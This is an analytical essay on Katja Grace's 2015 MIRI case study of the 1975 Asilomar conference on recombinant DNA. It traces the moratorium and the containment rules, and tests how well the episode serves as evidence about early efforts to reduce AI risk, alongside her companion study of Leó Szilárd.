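# Katja Grace's 2015 Case Study of the Asilomar Conference as Early Risk Mitigation

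## Why the report was written and what happened at Asilomar

In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide whether to go ahead with experiments on recombinant DNA, which is made in the laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists had voluntarily halted some of this work the previous summer because they feared creating new diseases. The attendees recommended that most of it resume under safety rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such American research, issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. People have since held up the conference as an example of scientists who spotted a danger in their own field and dealt with it in time.

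Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) is a 67-page case study of the conference as an early effort to reduce risk. Grace was a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI released the study as Technical Report 2015–9 on 30 June 2015, and the current version is dated 15 July. Its main finding is that the biologists were dealing with immediate dangers, which turned out to be almost non-existent, so the episode is weak evidence about action taken many years ahead.

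### The doubt behind the report

Grace studied Asilomar, a meeting about bacteria, for an AI institute because she wanted to know whether work on AI safety was "unrealistically ambitious". The features that made it seem that way came out of a conversation with Alexander Berger, then of GiveWell, an organization that researches where charitable donations do the most good. Grace settled on six: a new problem, little concern among eminent scientists, a complicated prediction, a solution with few other uses, little feedback, and a start at least fifteen years before the expected event.

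A year later AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, explained the reasoning in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), which uses the same six criteria. Very few successful efforts seem to meet them. People may rarely attempt such efforts, in which case the shortage of successes is little evidence about the odds. Or they may attempt them and usually fail, which would give some basis for pessimism about AI safety. Deciding between these explanations requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to inform a judgment of its chances, and someone has to check whether each supposed member belongs in it.

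Asilomar was a natural case to check because people already cited it as a success, as MIRI noted when it released the report. The wider project was at least a year old by then. In April 2014, Grace had interviewed a historian of nuclear secrecy about the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to prepare for nuclear weapons (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). A companion report on Szilárd followed in October 2015, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

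Grace asked how similar the Asilomar case was to present efforts to prepare for AI, whether it was successful, and what else people trying to reduce other risks might learn from it. The second question covers several kinds of success, since a precaution can be sensible given what people knew even if the danger turns out not to be real.

### Where the evidence came from

Grace did less archival research than a historian would and relied mostly on published accounts, above all *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the recombinant DNA controversy by Sheldon Krimsky, who was a critic of how the scientists had handled it. She also used letters and testimony by the biologist Maxine Singer, recorded recollections by several participants, and four new interviews. The interviewees were the Nobel Prize-winning biologists David Baltimore and Paul Berg, the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Berger.

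Only two of the four people Grace interviewed, Baltimore and Berg, had attended the conference. Church entered the field at around that time but did not attend, and Berger's interview was about early responses to risk in general. Baltimore and Berg had both helped organize the conference, and they were recalling it forty years later, after it had considerably improved their reputations. The printed sources partly correct for this, since they include complaints from Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two inventors of the disputed technique, who intensely disliked the conference.

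MIRI also cautioned that the conclusions "have not been separately vetted". Readers can do some of the vetting themselves, because the report's 179 endnotes quote the interview notes and other sources at length. The endnotes run from page 30 to page 64 and are longer than the argument. MIRI put the interview notes online as Google documents, though these may not open for every reader. Documents from the time of the events mostly confirm Grace's short chronology, with a few corrections.

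### From one experiment to a moratorium

The trouble began in Berg's laboratory at Stanford, where he and his colleagues built a molecule that combined DNA from Simian Virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumors in laboratory animals, with DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. The next step was to put the molecule into living *E. coli*, which would copy it as they multiplied. Grace dates the molecule to 1972 in the main text and to 1971 in an endnote. A 1975 letter by Singer supports 1972.

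*E. coli* was the standard organism of molecular biology, and it also lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a student of Berg's, described the plan at a course taught by Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Pollack was appalled. If the bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might carry tumor-virus genes. Growing the genes in bacteria could also raise their concentration, by a factor of a hundred million in Pollack's later account. Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but then asked other colleagues, and most of them disliked the idea too. Baltimore recalled thinking the probability of harm was small, but that nobody could argue it was zero. Berg postponed the experiment.

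At this stage the problem was still confined to a few people, because Berg's method needed many different enzymes and a lot of skill. That changed when Boyer described experiments he and Cohen had done that made joining DNA far easier. He presented them at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, held in New Hampshire on 11–15 June 1973.

The method depends on how DNA's two strands pair, with the chemical letter A always opposite T and G opposite C. Proteins called restriction enzymes each cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, makes a staggered cut that leaves each end with a short single strand reading AATT. Biologists call these "sticky ends" because any one of them can pair with any other, whichever organism the DNA came from. A second enzyme, DNA ligase, then seals the join.

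Boyer and Cohen used this to insert foreign DNA into plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry besides their main chromosome. EcoRI opens the ring, a fragment with matching ends fits into the gap, and ligase closes the ring. A bacterium that takes up the altered plasmid copies it and passes it on to its descendants. Berg told Grace that the procedure "could literally be a high school science experiment".

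The audience was excited, and some members saw the hazard at once. They discussed it that evening. The next morning, attendees voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. A smaller majority voted to make the letter public. Singer and Dieter Söll, who had chaired the meeting, wrote the letter, and *Science* published it that September. Baltimore's lecture slides, *Asilomar* (2017), reproduce the text. Singer and Söll warned that biologists could now create hybrid plasmids or viruses whose behavior nobody could predict. They conceded that no one had established any hazard, and asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem.

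Grace writes that the Academy responded by forming a group under Berg. But according to Baltimore's account in the slides, the Academy was slow to act, so Berg called a few people and formed an ad hoc group, which the Academy only later adopted as its own. The group drafted its statement in one day of meetings.

That statement, which *Science* printed in July 1974 over eleven signatures, called for the moratorium. It asked scientists throughout the world to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading:

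- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself in a cell, which covered the experiment Berg had shelved.

For a third type of experiment, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. (Grace writes at one point that the moratorium delayed three types of experiment, but the letter deferred only two.) The committee also asked the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research into the hazards and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its worry rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile science would have to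 wait or might never happen.

Nobody could enforce any of this. Grace reports that everyone complied, but according to Baltimore's slides, the only violations that came to light were in the USSR.

### The conference and its rules

The best source for checking facts about the conference is the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues filed with the Academy. It gives the dates as 24–27 February 1975, one day longer than in one of the recollections Grace quotes. It counts 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from abroad, and 21 from the news media. Later recollections give lower figures. Baltimore's slides list about 140 people and 16 reporters, and Berg told Grace that around 15 people came from the media. The committee's count is the most reliable because it was made at the time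 and includes a list of names.

Attendance was by invitation. The organizers invited people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or planning recombinant DNA work, and experts on the hazards. Working groups had met beforehand to draft papers on plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms. The conference also included a session on law and ethics. The organizers kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. In their free time, some participants held workshops to design bacteria that would be safer to work with. At the end of the third day, the organizing committee drafted a statement, which the participants debated, amended and voted on in the final session.

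The published version is Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its basic principle is that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. Physical containment uses equipment and laboratory practices, from lab coats to air locks, to keep organisms from escaping. Biological containment uses host organisms altered so that they should die outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses that cannot easily move into other hosts. The organizers considered biological containment the more important, because even strict laboratory procedure can fail.

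They then set out four levels, each adding to the one before.

| Risk level | Physical containment | Host organism and carrier DNA | Example of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; lab coats; prompt disinfection | No special requirement | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking up liquids by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing types, with safer ones to follow | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily swap genes |
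| Moderate | Gloves; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure kept below that outside | Types much less able to multiply outside the laboratory | Putting animal-virus DNA, or DNA from warm-blooded animals, into bacteria |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested types whose growth stays confined to the laboratory | Extending antibiotic resistance in the more virulent human pathogens |

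Berg and colleagues acknowledged that some of these placements were guesses. They found random fragments of DNA from higher organisms the hardest to judge. They put DNA from warm-blooded animals in the moderate class because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect humans.

The conference placed some experiments above the four levels and wanted nobody to do them yet with the containment then available. These were cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

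Berg's original plan to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli* now counted as moderate risk rather than forbidden, so it could proceed, but only in a host shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. The organizers expected such strains "in the near future", but they were still under construction in February 1975, so work of this kind had to wait.

The organizers wanted the standards to be strict at first and open to revision as evidence came in, with annual workshops to reassess them. They urged individual scientists to use the statement as a guide until national bodies produced their own codes.

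In the United States that took another sixteen months. The NIH had set up the advisory committee requested in the 1974 letter, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and it first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference closed. Grace's main text reads as though the NIH simply adopted the conference's guidelines, but an endnote quoting a 1985 law review article by John Barkstrom describes a dispute. When the RAC produced a draft in July 1975, forty-eight biologists petitioned the NIH, complaining that the draft "substantially" lowered the safety standards the scientific community considered necessary. The committee went back over the competing drafts, and public hearings followed. Barkstrom dates the final NIH Guidelines to 23 June 1976, which fits Berg's memory of that summer. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow them, but private companies did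 not.

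## How closely Asilomar resembles work on AI risk

Before asking whether Asilomar succeeded, Grace had to decide whether it belonged in the same reference class as work on AI risk. If so, its outcome would be evidence about how likely that work was to succeed. Otherwise, it could offer only practical tips. She scored it on the six features that made AI safety work look unpromising and concluded that it at least roughly shared four of them.

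| Criterion | What would count | Asilomar | AI risk in 2015, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The predicted event is unlike earlier problems | Partly | More novel |
| Low scientific concern | Highly credentialed, credible scientists are not very worried | No | AI researchers rarely led the work |
| Complex prediction | The prediction is more complicated than, say, the basic physics of climate change | Yes | About as hard to judge |
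| Specificity of solution | The precautions have little use if the danger is unreal | Mostly | Mixed |
| Low feedback | The response is a single attempt, with little chance to learn and correct | Mostly | Hard to compare |
| Early action | Work begins fifteen years or more before the event is expected | No | Most work did |

These verdicts are Grace's, and her own endnotes support some of them better than others.

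### The four rough matches

Recombinant organisms could be considered a novel risk because they would come from a new source. Nature produces many harmless organisms and very few extremely dangerous ones, but nobody could assume that a laboratory technique would produce them in the same proportions, especially one that moved genes between species that do not ordinarily exchange them. In other ways the risk was familiar. Doctors would still have responded to a new disease with gloves, quarantine and hospital beds. Species carried between continents were a precedent for organisms suddenly appearing where they have no close relatives, and biologists had long experience of mutants, which were usually weak. Grace judged AI the more novel risk because people worried about outcomes such as total unemployment or government by non-humans, for which no tested policies existed.

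Grace also notes that DNA often moves between organisms in nature, which she counts against novelty, but she adds that nobody knew this at the time of Asilomar. One of her endnotes suggests otherwise. It quotes Krimsky's account of a letter that the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis sent to Berg in September 1974, five months before the conference. Davis argued that recombinants arise in nature all the time, including in the human gut.

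Davis's letter also shows how complicated the prediction was. He reasoned that a new organism spreads only if it has an advantage over its competitors. If the laboratory's recombinants had such an advantage, they would already have arisen in nature and become widespread. Since they had not, he concluded that they had no advantage and that only laboratory workers were at risk. This argument assumes that the same combinations had already arisen in nature, which was hard to establish for something like a monkey virus joined to a bacterial plasmid.

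Other biologists argued from scenarios. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, considered what would happen if *E. coli* with genes for digesting cellulose settled in people's intestines. The bacteria would break down the roughage in the diet, and bowel disease, including cancer, might become more common. He described this in a letter to Ananda Chakrabarty, who replied that the same bacteria might let hungry people live on plants they could not otherwise digest. Judging a case like this required knowledge of bacteria, the spread of infections, and sometimes animal viruses, and few of the participants knew all three. Boyer later recalled that they had arrived "not knowing much about microbiology, infectious diseases and so on". Grace concluded that these risks were neither obviously simpler nor obviously harder to evaluate than those from AI.

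The moratorium is the clearest match on specificity, because it delayed promising research and had no evident value unless the danger was real. The conference was a little more useful apart from the danger, since the organizers included talks on the science to keep people from getting bored, though an ordinary scientific meeting would have been a better way to share that science. The main benefit that didn't depend on the danger was the improvement in general laboratory safety. Work on AI risk was also mixed. Basic research in decision theory might be worth having even if AI posed no danger, but a method for containing a dangerous AI would not be.

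The verdict on feedback is the most open to challenge. Grace focuses on the hazard itself, noting that nobody can recall an escaped pathogen and that a bad enough one leaves no second chance. She considers getting around this by tracking a measurable quantity tied to the disaster. For example, people who fear that climate change will halt the ocean current that warms Europe can monitor carbon dioxide levels without waiting for the current to stop. She found no strong equivalent for recombinant DNA.

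But her definition is about whether the response was a single attempt or a process that people could correct as they went. The biologists chose a process, since they planned to review their rules every year. By 2010 the NIH had revised its guidelines nearly thirty times, according to a source Grace quotes. The biologists also learned more about the size of the danger from each year of uneventful experiments. By her own definition, this looks like a third mismatch, or at least a partial one.

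### Leading biologists led the effort

The scientific concern is harder to dispute. Krimsky wrote that the signatures on the moratorium letter read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Berg and Baltimore organized the conference with Singer, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin. Baltimore won a Nobel Prize later in 1975, Berg in 1980 and Brenner in 2002. Because these prizes came after the conference, Krimsky's remark is a better guide to how their colleagues saw them at the time. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, already had a Nobel Prize when he signed the letter.

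Some eminent biologists disagreed. Watson soon changed his mind and opposed any regulation. Grace writes that Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, all of whom she describes as Nobel laureates, voted against the organizers' document at the end of the conference.

Grace appears to be mistaken in counting Cohen as a Nobel laureate. Stanley N. Cohen of Stanford, Boyer's collaborator, had not won a Nobel Prize when she wrote. A different Stanley Cohen, a biochemist at Vanderbilt University, shared the 1986 prize in medicine for work on growth factors. The passage she cites, from a history by Henry Bourne, describes only the two men Cohen saw voting with him as laureates, and it has a question mark after Lederberg's name. Cohen also told Bourne that he was voting against letting the organizers write up a "consensus" afterwards. That is an objection to the procedure, and it doesn't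 show how dangerous he thought the experiments were.

The mistake about whether Cohen won a prize does not change the score, because the leading biologists were split and the worried ones were in charge either way. Grace thought AI was different because the people leading the work on risk were rarely AI researchers and experts' public positions were more mixed.

This difference probably mattered a great deal to the outcome. The people who asked for the moratorium were among those who would have done the experiments, so they could begin by stopping their own work, as Berg had with SV40. A group of worried outsiders has to persuade the people who do the experiments, and in 1974 much of that persuading had already happened inside the field.

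### No preparation for distant dangers

Grace gives the most space to early action, where she found Asilomar least like AI safety work. The biologists worried about experiments that people were about to do. Baltimore recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered some talk of the longer term, but it was about benefits, such as gene therapy and crops that would need no fertilizer. Church, who was not there, also doubted that anyone had been much concerned about risks decades ahead. Krimsky complained that the organizers had looked only at experiments the participants wanted to do.

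The organizers' own writings also suggest that the conference focused on near-term risks. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that they left out genetic engineering partly because its applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". In 1978 Singer had called predicting the dates of scientific advances "a foolish exercise doomed to failure". Some of this is hindsight from people answering critics who thought the agenda too narrow. But in a 1975 letter, Baltimore gave the same reason for leaving out biological warfare, writing that the conference was more concerned with the effects of current research on public health.

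Grace searched the conference papers for concern about distant risks. One working group warned about growing recombinant bacteria on an industrial scale, for example to make insulin, and advised against it until someone had shown the bacteria to be safe. Trials of recombinant insulin in people began in 1980, only five years after the conference. The same group expected new hazards from putting genes into animal cells, which biologists had already done by 1973. Another group urged governments to ban military uses by treaty, but Grace could not tell how far off the group thought those uses were, and the conference had excluded the subject.

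This reasoning has a small gap, because whether action was early depends on when people expected the danger, and when the technology arrived is only a rough guide to that. Eli Lilly, a major producer of insulin, sent people to the conference, which is better evidence of what people expected. Baltimore also recalled that some early estimates of progress had been too optimistic, so the participants may have expected the technology even sooner than it came.

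Grace overstates one supporting point. She seems to say in the main text that every category of precaution applied to experiments that were already feasible, but in the endnote she claims only that each category covered *some* feasible experiments. The same categories could also have covered experiments that were still far off, though this doesn't show that anyone had such experiments in mind.

Grace argues that a precaution against a present danger can stay in force for a long time even if no one designed it for a distant one. This is her answer to the strongest reason for calling Asilomar early action, which is that its rules lasted for decades. She seems right, since the participants mostly expected the rules to loosen as they learned more, which would be an odd plan for people preparing for a future danger.

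### What the mismatches do to the inference

Suppose historians found *n* past efforts with all six features, and *s* of them had succeeded. The fraction *s/n* would be a crude estimate of how often such efforts work. Asilomar lacks two of the features, so it wouldn't count toward either number. Neither its admirers nor its critics can use it to show that efforts like AI safety succeed or fail.

Requiring a match on all six counts may be too strict, since hardly any historical case will meet that standard and partial matches may be all anyone has. A partial match can be informative when the missing features have little to do with success, but here they probably have a lot to do with it. Respected scientists can get their colleagues to comply, and a danger in next month's experiments is much easier to act on than one that may arrive in 2035. If Asilomar went well, these may be the reasons.

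Asilomar still supports a narrower lesson. Biologists stopped work over a danger that was fairly new, complicated and unproven, so those features do not rule out action when leading scientists are worried and the danger seems close. Grace started by asking whether people can act without those two advantages, and Asilomar provides no evidence either way.

Removing Asilomar from the list also leaves one fewer apparent success among efforts of this kind. This fits the original impression that such successes are rare, but it doesn't show whether they are rare because people usually fail or because they seldom try.

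### The companion case of Leó Szilárd

Grace's second case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, resembles work on AI risk more closely than Asilomar does. Szilárd was a Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. When a neutron strikes an atom and releases more than one new neutron, each of which strikes another atom, the number of reactions grows exponentially. He applied for a patent in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon, and got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936.

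Nobody yet knew of a reaction that would behave this way. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, only at the end of 1938. Alex Wellerstein, the historian whom Grace interviewed in 2014, said the patent essentially claimed that if such a reaction existed, one could build a chain from it. The patent also contained many wrong ideas, and Szilárd planned to start his search with iridium, fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein called him "half-crank and half-visionary" and saw no good reason for anyone in 1934 to think the idea would work. On this view, the other physicists' lack of interest was quite reasonable, so low concern among scientists may not show that the few who were concerned had foresight.

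According to MIRI's summary of Grace's findings, it is unclear whether Szilárd meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. His later campaign to stop physicists from publishing sensitive results went better, but it mostly ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to hold back a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Several countries started weapons programs as a result. Overall, Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

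In *Examples of early action on risks*, AI Impacts scored the patent on the six criteria:

- The threat was fairly novel, and there would have been little opportunity for feedback.
- Most other scientists took no interest for at least five years, partly because the physics was so speculative and complicated.
- The patent had few other uses, although it might have encouraged British nuclear research.
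- Szilárd quite plausibly expected the weapons to be at least fifteen years away, though nobody knows.

AI Impacts called this "a reasonably good example" and lists it on a page of cases that fit the criteria relatively well. The other three entries are Szilárd's secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940, the letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined nuclear weapons. The novel scores badly on specificity, since people write novels for many reasons besides averting disasters. The page does not include Asilomar.

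The score for the secrecy campaign looks generous. AI Impacts thought it plausible that Szilárd was still acting fifteen years ahead of the danger he expected. But MIRI credits him with predicting that such bombs could matter in the ongoing conflict with Germany. He was trying to keep results from the Germans in 1940, so he was not planning for a danger in 1955.

A bigger problem with the list as a sample is that its four entries are closely related. All of them concern nuclear weapons, and three concern Szilárd, who later wrote that he wanted the patent kept secret because he knew from reading Wells what a chain reaction would mean. As evidence about how often early action works, the list is closer to one case than to four. AI Impacts also assessed only how well each effort fits the reference class, and left the question of whether it worked for later.

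### How later writers used the series

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, reposted MIRI's announcement of the Szilárd report in November 2015. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord refers readers to the report for a detailed analysis of Szilárd's work on secrecy and thanks Grace for her comments.

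Ord judges Szilárd somewhat more favorably than Grace did. He points out that Szilárd persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and so relied on heavy water, which came from a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord admits in a footnote that even this success is uncertain. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

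Szilárd's case is the best available example of early action on a risk, but *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he and his colleagues may have made the risk worse. According to the post, they believed they were racing Hitler, although Germany had decided against a full weapons program in 1942, and by pushing for an American bomb they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade.

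By Wellerstein's account in his interview with Grace, Szilárd deserves much less of the blame for this, but also much less of the credit. Wellerstein doubted that the letter to Roosevelt had any effect on when the bomb was built. The letter led to a committee that paid for modest experiments, and the major effort came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and convinced the American science administrator Vannevar Bush. Ord's spending figures are consistent with this, since the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three. The forum post may still be right about the scientists as a group, because the British scientists also feared a German bomb.

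### The two mismatches in late 2026

Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety as it stood in 2015, and both differences between them can change over time.

Ord describes a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers and safety experts each said they were making "conservative" assumptions but meant opposite things. The researchers assumed that progress would not be faster than expected, and the safety experts assumed that it would. Fermi and Szilárd had differed over caution in the same way in 1939, with Szilárd taking the safety experts' side. The organizers of Asilomar were cautious in Szilárd's sense, but they were also the leading researchers in their field.

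AI has since moved some way toward that position. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, has dismissed such fears, so the field is divided, but biology was also divided in 1975. It would now be hard to score AI as a risk that doesn't worry eminent scientists, though signing a statement is a much smaller step than shelving an experiment.

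Whether work counts as early action depends partly on whether it starts at least fifteen years before people expect the danger. A project that began in 2015 to prepare for something expected in 2035 meets this criterion, but one that begins in December 2026 does not, because it has only about nine years. Much current safety work has an even shorter horizon because it tests systems that companies have already built, which is close to what the biologists were doing with their plasmids.

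Asilomar is probably a better guide to AI safety work that starts today than to the work Grace had in mind, which people began when the danger seemed decades away and few AI researchers shared their concern. It is no more informative about that earlier work than it was when she wrote the case study.

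## Whether the conference succeeded

The biologists at Asilomar achieved nearly everything they set out to do, but the danger they feared turned out to be almost non-existent. That could count as success or failure, so Grace asked separately whether the feared dangers existed, whether it was reasonable to fear them in 1975, whether the scientists met their immediate aims, whether they averted any harm, and whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. She calls the last of these counterfactual success. It matters most to anyone who wants to imitate the conference, because the next danger may be real.

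### The safety record

Berg wrote in 2004 that biologists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments in thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. Baltimore agrees in his slides that no danger materialized, and says that in hindsight the NIH Guidelines were "overly strict".

This record is better evidence about large harms than small ones. Krimsky complained in 2005 that no surveillance programs had checked whether laboratory workers caught the organisms they handled. People would have noticed an epidemic anyway, but they might have missed a mild infection in a technician.

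Experiments can also accidentally produce something more harmful than intended. Church told Grace about researchers who combined mousepox virus with IL-4, an immune signaling protein, expecting a less harmful virus, and got a more harmful one. He still thought an accidental disaster was very unlikely, because someone would have to accidentally make a dangerous organism and accidentally release it, and it would then have to survive in the wild. He said Berg's SV40 hybrid probably wouldn't have survived even if it had caused disease.

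Anyone who predicted disaster was wrong, but few of the organizers had predicted it. Berg recalled that his committee's members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though none of them could say the risk was zero. Grace concludes that people who held this view made fairly good forecasts, though not as good as those of people who thought the risk was even smaller.

The safe outcome is only weak evidence about who judged the risk better. Suppose, using numbers that are not from the case study, that one biologist gave recombinant DNA a 5% chance of proving disastrous and another gave it 0.1%. The first expected a safe outcome with probability 95% and the second with probability 99.9%, so the safe outcome favors the second by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1. One has to look at their reasons to tell which of them judged better.

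### Whether they should have known better

The participants never agreed on whether the conference succeeded. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks, but that they had no data and caution was sensible. Watson came to see the whole attempt at self-regulation as a mistake. Berg also told Grace that many of his colleagues now think they should have known better, because cells and microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. But he introduced this fact with "we now know", so some of the criticism is hindsight, though Davis had made the same argument in 1974.

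Grace was wary of relying on modern scientists to judge the concern. They have more facts than their predecessors, but probably not better judgment, and they may be answering different questions. One may mean that people in 1975 reasoned badly, and another that they should have discovered more. She found no strong evidence of a near miss and no strong argument for safety that people ought to have seen. She therefore deferred to the majority of the relevant scientists, who seem to have thought the concern worth acting on, and wrote that "we might tentatively suppose they were right".

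This inference is weak, and Grace's endnotes contain most of the reasons. A majority is good evidence when its members know the subject, judge independently and say what they think. Cohen recalled that people with contrary views at Asilomar were afraid to express them. Participants cast the final votes by show of hands, and one observer never saw more than five or six hands go up in opposition. Krimsky noted that few participants came from the health sciences and none represented environmental interests.

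The selection of participants probably biased the result too, though the direction is unclear. Richard Novick, who chaired the working group on plasmids, wanted people concerned about the consequences of the research, and a group chosen partly for its concern tends to favor caution. But most participants also stood to gain from the research, which gave them a reason to play down the danger.

Even people who voted honestly for precautions may have thought the risk was very small. Mertz, the student who had described Berg's plan to Pollack, gave up the project because she didn't want to be responsible for a disaster, even if the chance was only one in 10<sup>30</sup>. At those odds, the expected number of deaths would be far below one, even if the organism could kill everyone on Earth. Her decision is therefore very weak evidence about how dangerous the project was.

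A better defense of the biologists is that their caution sacrificed fairly little. Watson, who resented the delay, remembered it as lasting a couple of years, and the organizers made the rules easy to relax. That seems a reasonable sacrifice to avoid a harm that nobody could rule out and that might have been irreversible. This argument doesn't depend on a majority, but it does require the chance of disaster to have been more than negligible, which Davis disputed.

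### Immediate aims and harm averted

The scientists did well on their immediate aims, from the moratorium to the NIH Guidelines. Grace warns that she picked these actions in hindsight because they were important, so it is no surprise that they mostly worked.

The hazard research that Berg's committee requested in 1974 went less well. According to Krimsky, the few experiments the NIH sponsored left some core questions unresolved.

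There was almost no harm for the precautions to avert. They may have prevented some ordinary laboratory infections, but there would have been no recombinant plague even without them.

### If the danger had been real

Baltimore told Grace that he didn't know whether the preparations would have worked against a real danger. He thought the only serious way to find out was to take specific scenarios and ask whether particular safeguards would have averted them. Grace considers two broad scenarios.

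In Grace's first scenario, everything looks to the scientists as it did in 1975, but recombinant organisms are near the dangerous end of what people thought plausible. The scientists therefore take the same precautions, which would have helped somewhat. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that elaborate procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem. If the first escape destroys civilization, they delay it by about a month on average.

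The following arithmetic, which is not Grace's, extends her example to estimate how much better the containment would have to be. If escapes happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Halving the rate from 12 a year to 6 leaves about one chance in 400 of having no escapes in the first year. For a 90% chance of no escapes in ten years, *e*<sup>−10*r*</sup> must equal 0.9, which gives a rate of about 0.0105 a year, or one escape every 95 years. Containment would have to cut the original rate by a factor of roughly 1,100.

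No single laboratory rule is likely to do that, but the effects of separate barriers multiply if they fail independently. Two barriers that each stop all but one escape in 34 would together be enough. This is a good reason to combine physical and biological containment. But much depends on each barrier working as well as claimed. If one of them actually lets through one escape in three, the chance of ten safe years falls from 90% to about 31%.

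The biological barrier turned out to be weaker than people believed. Curtiss and others disabled *E. coli* by removing the genes for making a substance the bacteria need to live. Researchers supplied it in the laboratory, and any bacteria that escaped into a sewer were supposed to die without it. But the ordinary *E. coli* in sewers and human intestines make the substance and release it when they break open, and the disabled bacteria can feed on it.

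Church and his colleagues tested this decades later by breaking open wild *E. coli* alongside disabled strains, and the disabled strains survived. The researchers had developed a rival method of disabling bacteria, so they had some reason to find fault with the old one, but the mechanism is simple and plausible. The experiment doesn't show how many escaped bacteria would have survived in a real sewer. Still, if experiments like Berg's had been dangerous, laboratories would have relied on a faulty barrier for years without knowing it.

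In Grace's second scenario, the danger is real and also looks much worse to the scientists. They could have moved many experiments into a stricter class, but the conference had already found some too dangerous for the best containment available, so for the worst experiments the only remaining option was to stop. The moratorium shows that biologists could give up some experiments for some months, but Grace doubts that this is much evidence of whether they would have given up a whole field indefinitely. She suspects that their wish to continue might have prevailed if they had only a shared sense of moderate risk and no strong evidence.

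Grace asks only what the scientists would have done, but other people could have stopped the research too. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the ban to six. It also created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Berg remembered a senator calling the research the most dangerous work the country had ever undertaken and recommending a ban. At the time, many leading biologists were telling the public that the guidelines were adequate. If they had been alarmed, politicians would probably have gone much further. The harder case is one where the research is dangerous but looks no worse than it did in 1975, because nobody would have a reason to tighten the rules until something had escaped.

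### The side effects

The clearest benefit was better laboratory practice. Recombinant DNA attracted biochemists who had never handled pathogens. Berg recalled that their habits horrified experienced microbiologists, who saw students pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. The guidelines forced these newcomers to learn safer methods. Church thought the new emphasis on physical containment also made work with natural pathogens safer, and he considered those riskier than any recombinant form. The conference doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NIH already had a biohazards committee, and its reviewers were flagging grant proposals from people with little training in microbiology.

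The effect on public trust is less clear. Berg believed that scientists earned a lot of trust by drawing attention to the risks of their own work. Baltimore says the press coverage began to educate the public about the new biology, which he calls a huge benefit. But activists sued the NIH for issuing the guidelines without an environmental impact statement. Some scientists also regretted having spoken up; according to an official Grace quotes, Singer said she wouldn't touch another public policy issue for a hundred years.

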